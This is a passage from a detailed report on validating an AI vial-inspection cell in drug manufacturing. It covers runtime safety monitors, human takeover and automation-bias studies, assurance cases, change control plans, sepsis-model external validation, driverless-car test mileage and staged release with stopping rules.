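That proof depends on how well the brakes work. If wear has reduced their deceleration from 5 m/s² to 4 m/s², the arm needs 0.125 m to stop and can hit the rack at about 0.45 m/s. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) warns that formally verified controllers can act unsafely when the model behind the proof is inaccurate. Testers should therefore include worn brakes when they measure the stopping distance.

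A larger margin is safer but restricts the learned controller more. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off with several backup controllers for a mobile robot. During use, the system determines which states each backup can recover from and switches between backups as needed. It remained safe when the researchers injected faults.

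In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable, so the test for repeated switching also applies. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using test results to help set the monitor's thresholds. Testers should then check those thresholds on new runs.

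This design protects against dangerous movement, but it doesn't help with a doubtful vial, because nobody has a simple, verified rule for recognising every crack. The cell's fallback for doubtful vials is a person.

### How quickly can a person take over?

Research on automated driving offers the most data. Takeover time is usually measured from the car's request until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and cites an analysis of 520 cases with an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

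The average is a poor basis for a time limit because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. For example, if takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 2 seconds and an average of 2.75, one driver in 20 needs more than 7.5 seconds and one in 100 more than 12.9. Many experiments allow 7 seconds, which some researchers consider too short. Liang and colleagues propose adding a buffer to each driver's predicted takeover time. In the studies that recommended a limit, the buffer averaged 6 seconds. But a very early request can look like a false alarm.

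Even eight seconds can be too little time for a driver to avoid a collision. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) had people read a text in a simulated car travelling at 110 km/h. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, while two faster cars approached in the other lane. Of 113 drivers, 50 collided with another vehicle. The researchers had chosen a scenario known to split drivers about evenly, so this is not a collision rate for ordinary roads. They also excluded five people for technical problems or for improper manoeuvres, such as not responding. An acceptance test would have to count a driver who doesn't respond as a failure.

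*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports that two real cars gave far less warning, signalling the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving the lane.

A fast takeover may still be a bad one, because quick responses can come with abrupt braking and smaller safety margins (*Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, 2026). In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues let 24 people nap in a simulator, then gave them 30 seconds to take over before the car would stop by itself. People made more driving errors after waking from deeper sleep. Testers should therefore keep measuring for several minutes after the takeover.

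### Do people catch the system's mistakes?

Designers of AI systems that can abstain often assume that when the system abstains, people will decide as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who each treated nine written cases of patients with breathing failure. Where the AI's predictions were nearly all wrong, clinicians' accuracy was 62% without AI and 50% when they saw the predictions. When the system hid those predictions and told clinicians it was deferring to them, accuracy partly recovered. But clinicians failed to give needed treatment more often than they did without AI. An inspector might likewise take "undecided" to mean that the model had found no defect.

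People can also miss more problems when a system reports none. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer. Radiologists detected 71% of those cancers unaided and 39% with the AI. They handled the AI's false alarms better than its misses.

Counting how often people agree with an AI's wrong answer overstates the harm the AI causes, because some would have made the same mistake alone. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and pathologists gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, their unaided answer had also been wrong, so only 12 went from right to wrong.

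*AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians followed the AI in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. The paper doesn't give unaided results for those images, so it is unclear how many of the errors the AI caused. A plant should record each inspector's unaided decision on the same vials.

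Time pressure can make these errors worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI. In about 7% of cases, they abandoned a correct estimate after the AI gave wrong advice. A time limit didn't make this happen more often, but it made the errors larger.

In some studies, experience helps people resist wrong AI advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents reviewed written breast-imaging cases. Early-stage residents chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong, compared with 90.7% and 89.3% for advanced residents. But in a 2023 experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, even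 very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when a supposed AI gave wrong advice. That system had been right on the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it.

How the plant presents the AI's verdict may also matter. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers of mammograms corrected 13.6% of the first reader's errors when they didn't know whether that reader was an AI or a radiologist, and 19.1% when they did.

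### Acceptance criteria for the person

The draft Annex 22 lets a company test a model less when an operator makes the decision. According to Pharmaceutical Online, clause 3.3 then requires the company to monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any manual process. The operator therefore needs acceptance criteria too. These criteria are illustrative.

| Part | Limit |
|---|---|
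| Response time | Someone reaches the cell within five minutes of at least 95% of alarms |
| Correct rejections | Inspectors reject at least 95% of the defective vials that the cell hands over |
| False rejections | Inspectors reject at most 10% of the sound vials that the cell hands over |
| Load during the test | Ordinary shifts with about 108 flags a day, about 8% of them right |

Workload matters because an inspector who expects a defect in every flagged vial will look harder than one who has just cleared 20 false alarms. Testers should add known defective vials to normal work without telling inspectors when. They need to use 59 of these vials, spread over several inspectors and shifts, and the inspectors need to catch them all.

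The two limits also multiply. If the cell hands over 95% of the defective vials it can't judge and inspectors reject 95% of those, together they catch only about 90%.

### One cause, several failures

Parts that share a cause of failure, such as the two label readers on one network, can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

To choose combinations, testers list what the parts share and write down what each shared cause would do.

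| Cause | What can fail together in the cell |
|---|---|
| Power dip | The camera goes blind, the network drops and the server restarts |
| Product change | The glass, the target weight and the settings all change within minutes |
| Hot day | The pictures get noisier, the lamp dims and the computer slows down |
| Cleaning | A film stays on the lens, the camera moves and the scale's cable comes loose |

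Pairwise tests can miss groups of three like these, so testers should add each group as its own case.

Parts may also recover at different times. After a power dip, the camera might return in 20 seconds, the network in 90 seconds and the server in five minutes. For more than a minute the cell would have pictures but no connection, and then a connection but nowhere to store its verdicts. About 35 vials would arrive before everything worked again. The test plan should specify the required response for each period.

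Two identical cameras on one power supply both stop working if the supply fails, and two copies of one model make the same mistakes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

Failures without a shared cause can still coincide if one of them lasts a long time. If the lamp fades unnoticed for 30 days a year and the database sends wrong settings 12 times a year, about one of those 12 errors will occur while the lamp is dim.

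### The cell's combined case

The cell is inspecting product A, which comes in clear glass. The database sends the settings for product B, which comes in darker glass but has the same fill weight. The lamp has also faded to 70% of its normal output. Each product's settings include the lowest brightness that the detector treats as normal, and this limit is lower for product B. If the cell loaded product B's settings, the detector would treat the dim pictures as normal and the lamp alarm would not sound.

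All times below are illustrative.

| Time | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The stand-in database sends a complete set of settings for product B, with today's date |
| 0.1 s | The cell compares the product name with the batch order, finds a mismatch and keeps product A's settings |
| 0.2 s | The cell stops taking in vials |
| 2 s | The arm puts down the vial it is holding among the undecided ones and parks |
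| 3 s | The cell sounds an alarm that names both products, and photographs a fixed grey tile at a fixed exposure |
| 4 s | The tile is 30% too dark, so the cell adds a lamp alarm and blocks the restart |
| 60 s | If nobody has acknowledged the alarms, the cell calls the shift supervisor and stays stopped |
| By 300 s | An operator is at the cell, confirms that the line is running product A and leaves the new settings unloaded |
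| Restart | The cell restarts only when the lamp is new, the tile has its normal brightness and the database sends product A's settings |

The cell needs the tile because its usual lamp detector averages over hundreds of vials, and none arrive while the cell is stopped. Without the tile, the operator could correct the settings and restart the cell under the dim lamp. The alarm might then not sound for another 500 vials, or 72 minutes.

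The lamp was dim before the database error, so the cell must hold every vial it has handled since the last good photograph of the tile. If it photographs the tile only at the start of each eight-hour shift, there could be 3,333 such vials, and many would have left the cell's one-hour hold. With hourly photographs, there are at most about 417, all still in the hold. People should inspect the held vials at a bench with its own light.

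Testers run the cell with neither fault, with each fault alone and with both, so they can tell which fault caused each response. They also reverse the order of the faults, so that the wrong settings arrive before the lamp fades. In another run, they switch off the product check to confirm that the wrong settings hide the lamp fault. The plant will destroy the vials used in this run. Some runs should take place at night without warning, because meeting the five-minute limit depends on who is on shift.

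## What evidence must be on file at release, and when must tests be repeated?

The plant's test file must contain enough records for an inspector who arrives two years after the tests to work out why the plant released the cell.

| Part of the file | What it holds for the vial cell | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Products, glass types, defect types and line speeds | Whether the plant uses the cell only for these |
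| Hazard list | Every failure the team identified, with the test or other measure that addresses it | Whether any hazard has neither |
| Approved plan | Criteria, scripts and allowed failures | Whether the approval came before the first test |
| Versions | Model, thresholds, software, camera, lamp and computer | Whether the plant now runs what it tested |
| Test data | Photographs, vials, correct answers and access log | Whether any developer saw the data |
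| Raw results | Verdict, score and time for each vial | Whether the reported rates are right |
| Deviations | Void runs, excluded vials and failed criteria | Whether the testers dropped bad results |
| Remaining risks | Failures that the cell can't detect or that nobody tested | Whether the person who signed knew about them |
| Decision | Names, dates and conditions of release | Who is responsible |

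PIC/S asks companies to keep the actual test data and, where relevant, the physical test objects. This matters if someone later disputes a label. Suppose the cell is allowed to miss at most four of 100 vials labelled as cracked, and it fails because it accepts five. If two of those five were sound and mislabelled, the cell really missed only three and should have passed. The plant can check this under a microscope if it has kept the vials. PIC/S expects the plant to hold and review this documentation even when a supplier trained and tested the model.

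### From a file to an argument

A file can be complete and still not show that the cell is safe. An assurance case adds the reasoning, in the form of a claim, an argument for it and the evidence on which the argument rests. The safety case that UL 4600 requires for autonomous vehicles is one kind. For the cell, one branch might read:

- **Claim:** a dim lamp does not lead the cell to release cracked vials.
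- **Argument:** the model still catches cracks at every light level at which the cell may run, and the cell stops below the lowest of them.
- **Evidence:** sensitivity at each level, and the alarms in 59 dimming episodes.
- **Open doubts:** a technician dimmed the lamp in minutes, whereas ageing takes months. Most of the cracks came from a tool.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains why a checklist may not be enough. Older safety standards assign software a safety level and prescribe measures for that level, but the European machinery standards did not cover machine learning in safety functions. The paper proposes that makers choose their own measures and argue that these are enough in the given case. This approach is more flexible than a checklist but depends more on the reader's judgement.

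Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a method for building such a case while the model is still in development. It has six stages:

1. Define what the model does in the larger system and which hazards it can contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as a minimum sensitivity for cracks in dim light.
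3. Specify and collect data that fit those requirements.
4. Train the model and justify the choices made.
5. Check the model against the requirements with data that the developers did not use.
6. Put the model into the system and test the whole.

Each stage adds evidence and part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method, which requires 34 items of evidence, to a neural network that detects pedestrians for emergency braking. The example is a good guide to the work involved, but it can't show whether the method prevents accidents, because the system runs only in a simulator and under narrow conditions.

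Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports this and overlook evidence that doesn't. She proposed that they try to show that it is unsafe instead. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review had found a similar bias. The people involved in the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades.

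Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case was badly made, and Haddon-Cave recommended improving safety cases instead of abolishing them. In eliminative argumentation, developed by John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the writers of a safety case list reasons why a claim could be false, and confidence grows only as they rule these out. In Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0, writers also record and answer possible objections. These changes meet much of Leveson's criticism, but writers can still choose to list only the doubts that are easy to answer, so the plant should have somebody outside the project add others.

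### The cell's evidence

All results in this table are illustrative.

| Failure class | Challenge | Tests | Criterion | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Changes in glass tint, some replayed and some artificial | 59 changes | Alarm for at least 95% | 59 alarms | Pass |
| Missing data | No fill weight for cracked and underfilled vials | 59 of each | Reject or hand over at least 95% of each | None accepted | Pass |
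| Unusual input | Greener glass that the plant has not approved | 400 vials | "Undecided" for at least 95% | Verdict on 7 | Pass |
| Physical fault | Lamp at 100%, 90% and 80% of normal output | 100 cracked vials per level | Catch at least 90% at each level | Missed 3, 4 and 7 | Fail at 80% |
| Dependency failure | Late, partial, wrong and outdated answers from five services | 93 answers | Correct fallback for at least 95% | 1 wrong | Pass |

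The last row passes because the plan allowed one error in it. The error occurred when the stand-in database sent complete settings with one value slightly wrong, and the cell used them. The cell would probably make the same mistake every time, so the plant still has to list it among the remaining risks.

In the lamp row, the model caught 93 of 100 cracked vials at 80% brightness. That rate is above the 90% limit, but its lower confidence bound is only about 87%, so the plant can't release the cell as planned.

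### What can the plant do about a failed criterion?

After investigating the cause, the plant can retrain the model with dim photographs and test it on new vials. Retraining can change the result of any test, so the plant has to repeat the tests in the other rows too. It should also use a larger sample. A model that really catches 95% of cracks at 80% brightness has only a 44% chance of passing a test with 100 vials, which allows up to four misses. With 200 vials and up to 12 misses allowed, its chance rises to about 80%.

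A second option is to narrow the intended use to 90% brightness or above. The existing results support this if the testers committed in the test plan to start at full brightness, work downwards and accept each level until the first failure. The chance of accepting an inadequate level is then at most 5%, because the first inadequate level tested would have to pass by luck. If the plan had no such rule, the plant should repeat the test at 90% with new vials. Either way, the plant must raise the brightness at which the cell stops and retest the alarm.

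The plant can also add a control, such as a sensor that increases the lamp's current as the lamp ages. It then has to test the control too, including what happens when the sensor breaks.

The plant may not lower the limit to 85% just so that the cell passes. Lowering it makes no vial safer, and if the plant can set the limit after seeing the result, no cell can fail. Occasionally the original limit is a mistake, for instance because somebody copied it from another product. In that case, a person who hasn't seen the results should set a new limit based on the harm, the testers should repeat the test with new vials, and the plant should keep both results on file.

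### When does evidence lapse?

Test evidence applies to the system and conditions that the plant tested. PIC/S asks the company to evaluate every change to the model, the system, the process or the physical objects the model examines, and to justify any decision not to retest.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any verdict | All five classes |
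| New camera | Verdicts and the detectors' reference photographs | Every test that uses photographs |
| New site | Results for local products, services and staff | Tests on local vials, dependency tests and response times |
| New glass supplier | Verdicts and false alarm rates | Detection limits and the unusual-input test |
| New threshold | The balance between missed defects and false rejects | Recalculate from stored scores, then confirm on new vials |
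| New computer or execution software | Close verdicts and response times | Stored photographs and timing tests |

Some changes need no new test. If the plant corrects a spelling mistake in an alarm message, a short justification is enough.

Unannounced changes are harder to control, and PIC/S asks for measures that detect them. One is a hash, a short code calculated from the model file. Changing even one bit of that file almost certainly changes the hash, so each time the cell starts, it can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one in the test file. This check won't detect a new lamp or a change to a threshold stored outside the model file.

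### Agreeing on changes in advance

A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to FDA. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get FDA's agreement to specific changes, and the tests for them, when first seeking authorisation. FDA's final, non-binding guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends describing the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that an approved device that changes according to its plan needs no supplementary application if it remains safe and effective.

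FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance gives hypothetical examples of when a change needs a new submission. In one, a maker of software that analyses skin lesions has a plan for adding smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. It may add two such phones without a new submission after its tests show equivalent performance, but it needs one to use a heat-sensing camera or to offer the software directly to patients. In another example, the plan covers the change, but the maker needs a new submission because it has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the plan.

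If a change fails its criteria, the maker records the failure and does not introduce the change. The maker may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A plan does not give general permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

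The 2024 edition also recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version just before it. Comparison with the original prevents small losses from adding up. If each update is allowed to lose two percentage points of sensitivity against its predecessor, five updates can lose ten.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, describe an update to Fibresolve made under such a plan. The system helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans. The second version also uses age, sex and a breathing measurement, and uses the first version when these are missing. On the same 300 patients, sensitivity was 44.6% for the new version and 41.0% for the old. The new version met the plan's preset non-inferiority margin of ten percentage points.

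That margin is generous enough to have allowed a true sensitivity of about 31%, missing nearly a quarter of the cases that the first version finds. Each further version tested on the same patients also has another chance to pass by luck. There is little evidence for the fallback, since only eight of the 29 patients who needed it had the disease. The paper lists the maker, IMVARIA, among its affiliations.

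Few AI devices have these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) from 2024. The two studies evidently selected devices differently.

The EU AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification unless the provider defined the change in advance. However, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

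A plan should also cover the case in which neither version is safe. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes software that evaluates the retrained model and the model in use separately. In a staged test with corrupted data, the software rejected a retrained model for predicting sepsis that caught only 42.8% of cases. It also raised an alarm because the model in use was failing on the same data. In the vial cell, the right response would be to stop and have people inspect the vials.

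### Who should run the tests?

The maker should run most of the tests during development because it knows where the system is weak and can repair faults as soon as it finds them. But its developers want the system to pass, and they tend to test for the failures they designed it to handle.

An independent team in the same company is better suited to run the final test. It can prepare the defective vials, keep them sealed and report to the quality department instead of the project manager. However, it still works for a company that wants to start production, and it may share the developers' assumptions about what a crack looks like.

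An outside body can reject the cell without endangering its own colleagues' project, and it may have seen other makers' systems fail. It also costs more, knows the process less well and usually depends on the maker for information and fees. The EU AI Act lets providers assess most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III themselves, while many medical devices already need an outside assessment.

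Independent reviewers do not always check carefully. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod's safety case, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to check the work properly.

For a cell that can release a dangerous injection, the plant should use all three. The outside body doesn't have to repeat every test. If it reruns 59 randomly chosen tests and every result matches the file, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the recorded results are wrong. It should also bring its own defective vials, because rerunning the plant's tests can't reveal a defect that the plant never thought to include.

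## How well do results before use predict behaviour in use?

The cell can perform differently in production even if every result in its file is correct. Researchers have measured this gap by testing the same models under artificial and natural changes, and by comparing makers' figures with results from hospitals.

### Artificial and natural changes to images

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise, blur or simulated fog. Others used unaltered photographs from a new source, such as ImageNetV2, which was a later attempt to reproduce the ImageNet test set.

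The researchers first had to separate robustness from accuracy, because one model can score higher than another on new photographs and still have lost more accuracy. For example, one model might fall from 80% on the ordinary test to 75% on new photographs, while another falls from 90% to 76%. They therefore predicted each model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the ordinary test, and counted only accuracy above that prediction as robustness.

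By this measure, robustness to artificial corruption was a poor guide to robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24, so it explained only about 6% of the variation. For robustness to tiny changes calculated to fool the model, the correlation was −0.05. Ordinary accuracy, by contrast, predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly among models without special robustness training.

These models are old, and the 0.24 comes from an average over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better. For the vial cell, the result suggests that a test with a dimmed lamp is good evidence of how the cell will handle dim lamps, but weak evidence of how it will handle glass from a new supplier.

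### A sepsis model outside its maker's data

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 and measured an AUROC of 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

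Part of the gap came from the definition of a correct answer. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researcher considers imprecise. Later tests elsewhere also gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two emergency departments.

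Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, starting when each one switched it on (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026).

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
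|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the maker's figures predicted the AUROC fairly well, but they were much less useful for setting an alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. All four health systems had also tuned the model on their own patients beforehand, so the study doesn't show how the model performs without tuning.

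The last row matters because the 60% applies only to the cases that remained. If the excluded cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The AUROCs in the table count each hospital visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers tested whether each score predicted sepsis within four hours, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis.

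### Simulated and real robots

Simulated success rates can also be far from real ones, as they were for the robot with a black scene camera. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) therefore use a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. They run some trials both in simulation and on the robot, and measure how much the results differ.

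Suppose the cell's arm succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated runs. The plant repeats 50 of those runs on the real arm. The simulated arm succeeded in 46 of the 50 and the real one succeeds in 43, a difference of six percentage points. Subtracting that difference from 92% gives a corrected estimate of 86%, which is still uncertain because the correction comes from only 50 real runs. In the researchers' experiments, the method reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally precise result by a little over 20%, which is useful but leaves most of the work on the real robot.

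### How many miles would show a low death rate?

Some harms are too rare for any practical test. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the zero-failure formula gives 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles.

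A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Showing that the cars are actually safer takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, λ₀, then λ₁ = 0.872 × 10⁻⁸, and a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success needs

*n* = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]² ≈ 11 billion miles.

The fleet would take about 500 years, and roughly 99 people would die in its crashes. With a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Measuring more common events takes far fewer miles.

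| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that the death rate for human drivers is known and fixed. That rate had already fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

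The number of years depends on the size of the fleet. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, includes the objection that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. That is true, but a company with 100,000 driverless cars on public roads has already released them, so those miles would not be a test before use.

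Waymo reported that its fleet had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, that distance would result in about 1.4 deaths. A fleet with the same rate would have a 25% chance of causing none, so 127 million miles provide almost no evidence about the fleet's death rate.

These miles provide more evidence about injuries, because human drivers would cause about 98 over that distance. By the same formula, 16 million miles are enough to show that a fleet has halved the injury rate. But the comparison must be with human drivers on similar roads, and it is little guide to safety on roads where the cars don't operate. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so the total could look good even if the newest version had a serious fault. And the formula assumes that events are independent, but the San Francisco power cut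 affected many cars at once.

### Should effort move from testing to monitoring?

Results like these support the view that companies should shift effort from testing before release to monitoring afterwards. Bhandari (2026), in *CSV Assumes The AI System Sits Still*, makes this case for drug companies, which he advises on compliance. He once found a validation file with every signature current, although the site had retrained the model twice since approving the plan. Even if a model isn't retrained, its inputs can change, and drift triggers no error message. He argues that a thicker validation file adds detail about the period when the model is most stable, but doesn't show when it later drifts.

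FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a discussion document and not guidance, similarly describes retrospective tests and static benchmarks as useful for a baseline but "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Tests before use also cannot measure rare harms, because only wide use produces enough cases.

One reason to test before use is that monitoring detects harm only after it has happened. If the cell's sensitivity drops from 95% to 90%, the plant needs confirmed results for about 220 defective vials to detect the change. By then, the cell has accepted about 11 more defective vials than it would have at 95%. This assumes that people find and confirm every defect, which few plants could keep up indefinitely.

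Monitoring also relies on alarms and fallbacks, which can break unnoticed until someone tests them. A plant that waits for a real failure to test its fallback exposes patients to the risk that it won't work.

Bhandari's main example supports this second position at least as well as his own. A company validated a model that classified complaints as critical, major or minor. A few months after release, the model and the staff disagreed on about one complaint in seven. A quarter of the disagreements were fair differences of judgement. In the rest, the model underestimated the severity of complaints about a product family that was rare in its training data, or overestimated it for a site whose records were short and untidy. The company could have known about both groups before release, and Bhandari says it should have set separate acceptance criteria for them.

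He also wants monitoring in place before the system goes live, so the disagreement is mainly about where extra effort does most good. If the team can name a condition and create it, testing it beforehand takes less effort and harms nobody. Monitoring is better for changes that nobody foresaw and for harms too rare to measure in a test. The more a plant relies on monitoring, the more thoroughly it has to test the detectors, so moving effort to monitoring doesn't remove work from the release file. FDA's approach already combines testing and monitoring. Yoo and Bailey report in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* that, under the agency's earlier draft guidance, a monitoring plan can count as a risk control in the submission a maker files before sale.

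### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. The silent trial of the mammography system in London, for example, showed that the system's threshold was no longer suitable, before this affected any woman's care.

Running a system silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, also stops it from influencing the diagnoses it is tested against. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions of their system silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts, so the new version gave alerts while the old one ran unseen on the same patients. The new version did better at every site. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch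 to the new version, which is some reassurance that its alerts did not distort the comparison.

A silent trial of the vial cell can also give an estimate of how many defective vials both the cell and the inspectors missed. Suppose that over ten days the inspectors reject 180 defective vials, the cell would have rejected 190, and 171 are on both lists. The cell caught 171 of the inspectors' 180, or 95%. If it also catches 95% of all defective vials, there were 190 / 0.95 = 200. The two lists cover 199 of them, so both missed about one. If the cell and the inspectors tend to miss the same faint cracks, the true number missed is higher.

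A silent trial can't show how people respond to the cell, or whether it stops the line correctly.

### Limited release and stopping rules

The next step is to let the system act on a small share of cases, with the old process as a backup. Kalra and Paddock recommend such pilot studies for driverless cars, with developers, insurers, government and consumers sharing the liability. They also recommend regulations that include scheduled reviews and changes from the start.

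The plant could give the cell 1,000 vials a day, about two of them defective, and have people inspect every vial it accepts. The plant should write the stopping rule before starting, because staff who have waited months for the cell will find reasons to continue. For example, it could stop if the cell misses seven of the first 60 defective vials.

| True miss rate | Chance that the rule stops the cell |
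|---|---|
| 5% (acceptable) | 3% |
| 20% (unacceptable) | 97% |

The plant can check the count of misses every day without raising the 3%, because the count never goes down. At a miss rate of 20%, the seventh miss comes after an average of about 35 defective vials, or 17 to 18 days. If the inspectors catch 90% of what the cell misses, on average fewer than one of those seven vials reaches a patient.

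A rule based on counts is too slow for severe failures, so the plant should also stop at once if, for example, the arm puts a single reject among the accepted vials. The plant can stop only while the old process still works, so it must keep enough trained inspectors until the release is complete.

### Testing on shifts as they appear

Correct answers often arrive too late for monitoring to help. In October 2026, Leest and colleagues proposed counterfactual model testing as a way to keep testing in the meantime. Engineers take old data with known answers, alter it to reproduce the changes they currently see in production, and run the model again.

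The method uses importance weighting to reproduce a change in the cases themselves. When the logs show a recording fault, the method adds the same fault to the old records.

In the earlier example, greenish glass rises from 20% to 50% of the cell's defective vials. In this version, the lamp has also dimmed slightly. Sensitivity in the stored tests was as follows (illustrative figures).

| | Clear glass | Greenish glass | 20% greenish | 50% greenish |
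|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lamp | 96% | 86% | 94% | 91% |
| Slightly dim lamp | 94% | 80% | 91% | 87% |

Either change alone leaves the cell above a 90% limit, but both together take it below.

Leest and colleagues tested the method on real data sets in which the cases had changed, and added faults themselves. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

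| Data | Assume no change | Reproduce the cases only | Reproduce the fault only | Reproduce both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music service customers | 13.5 | 4.5 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
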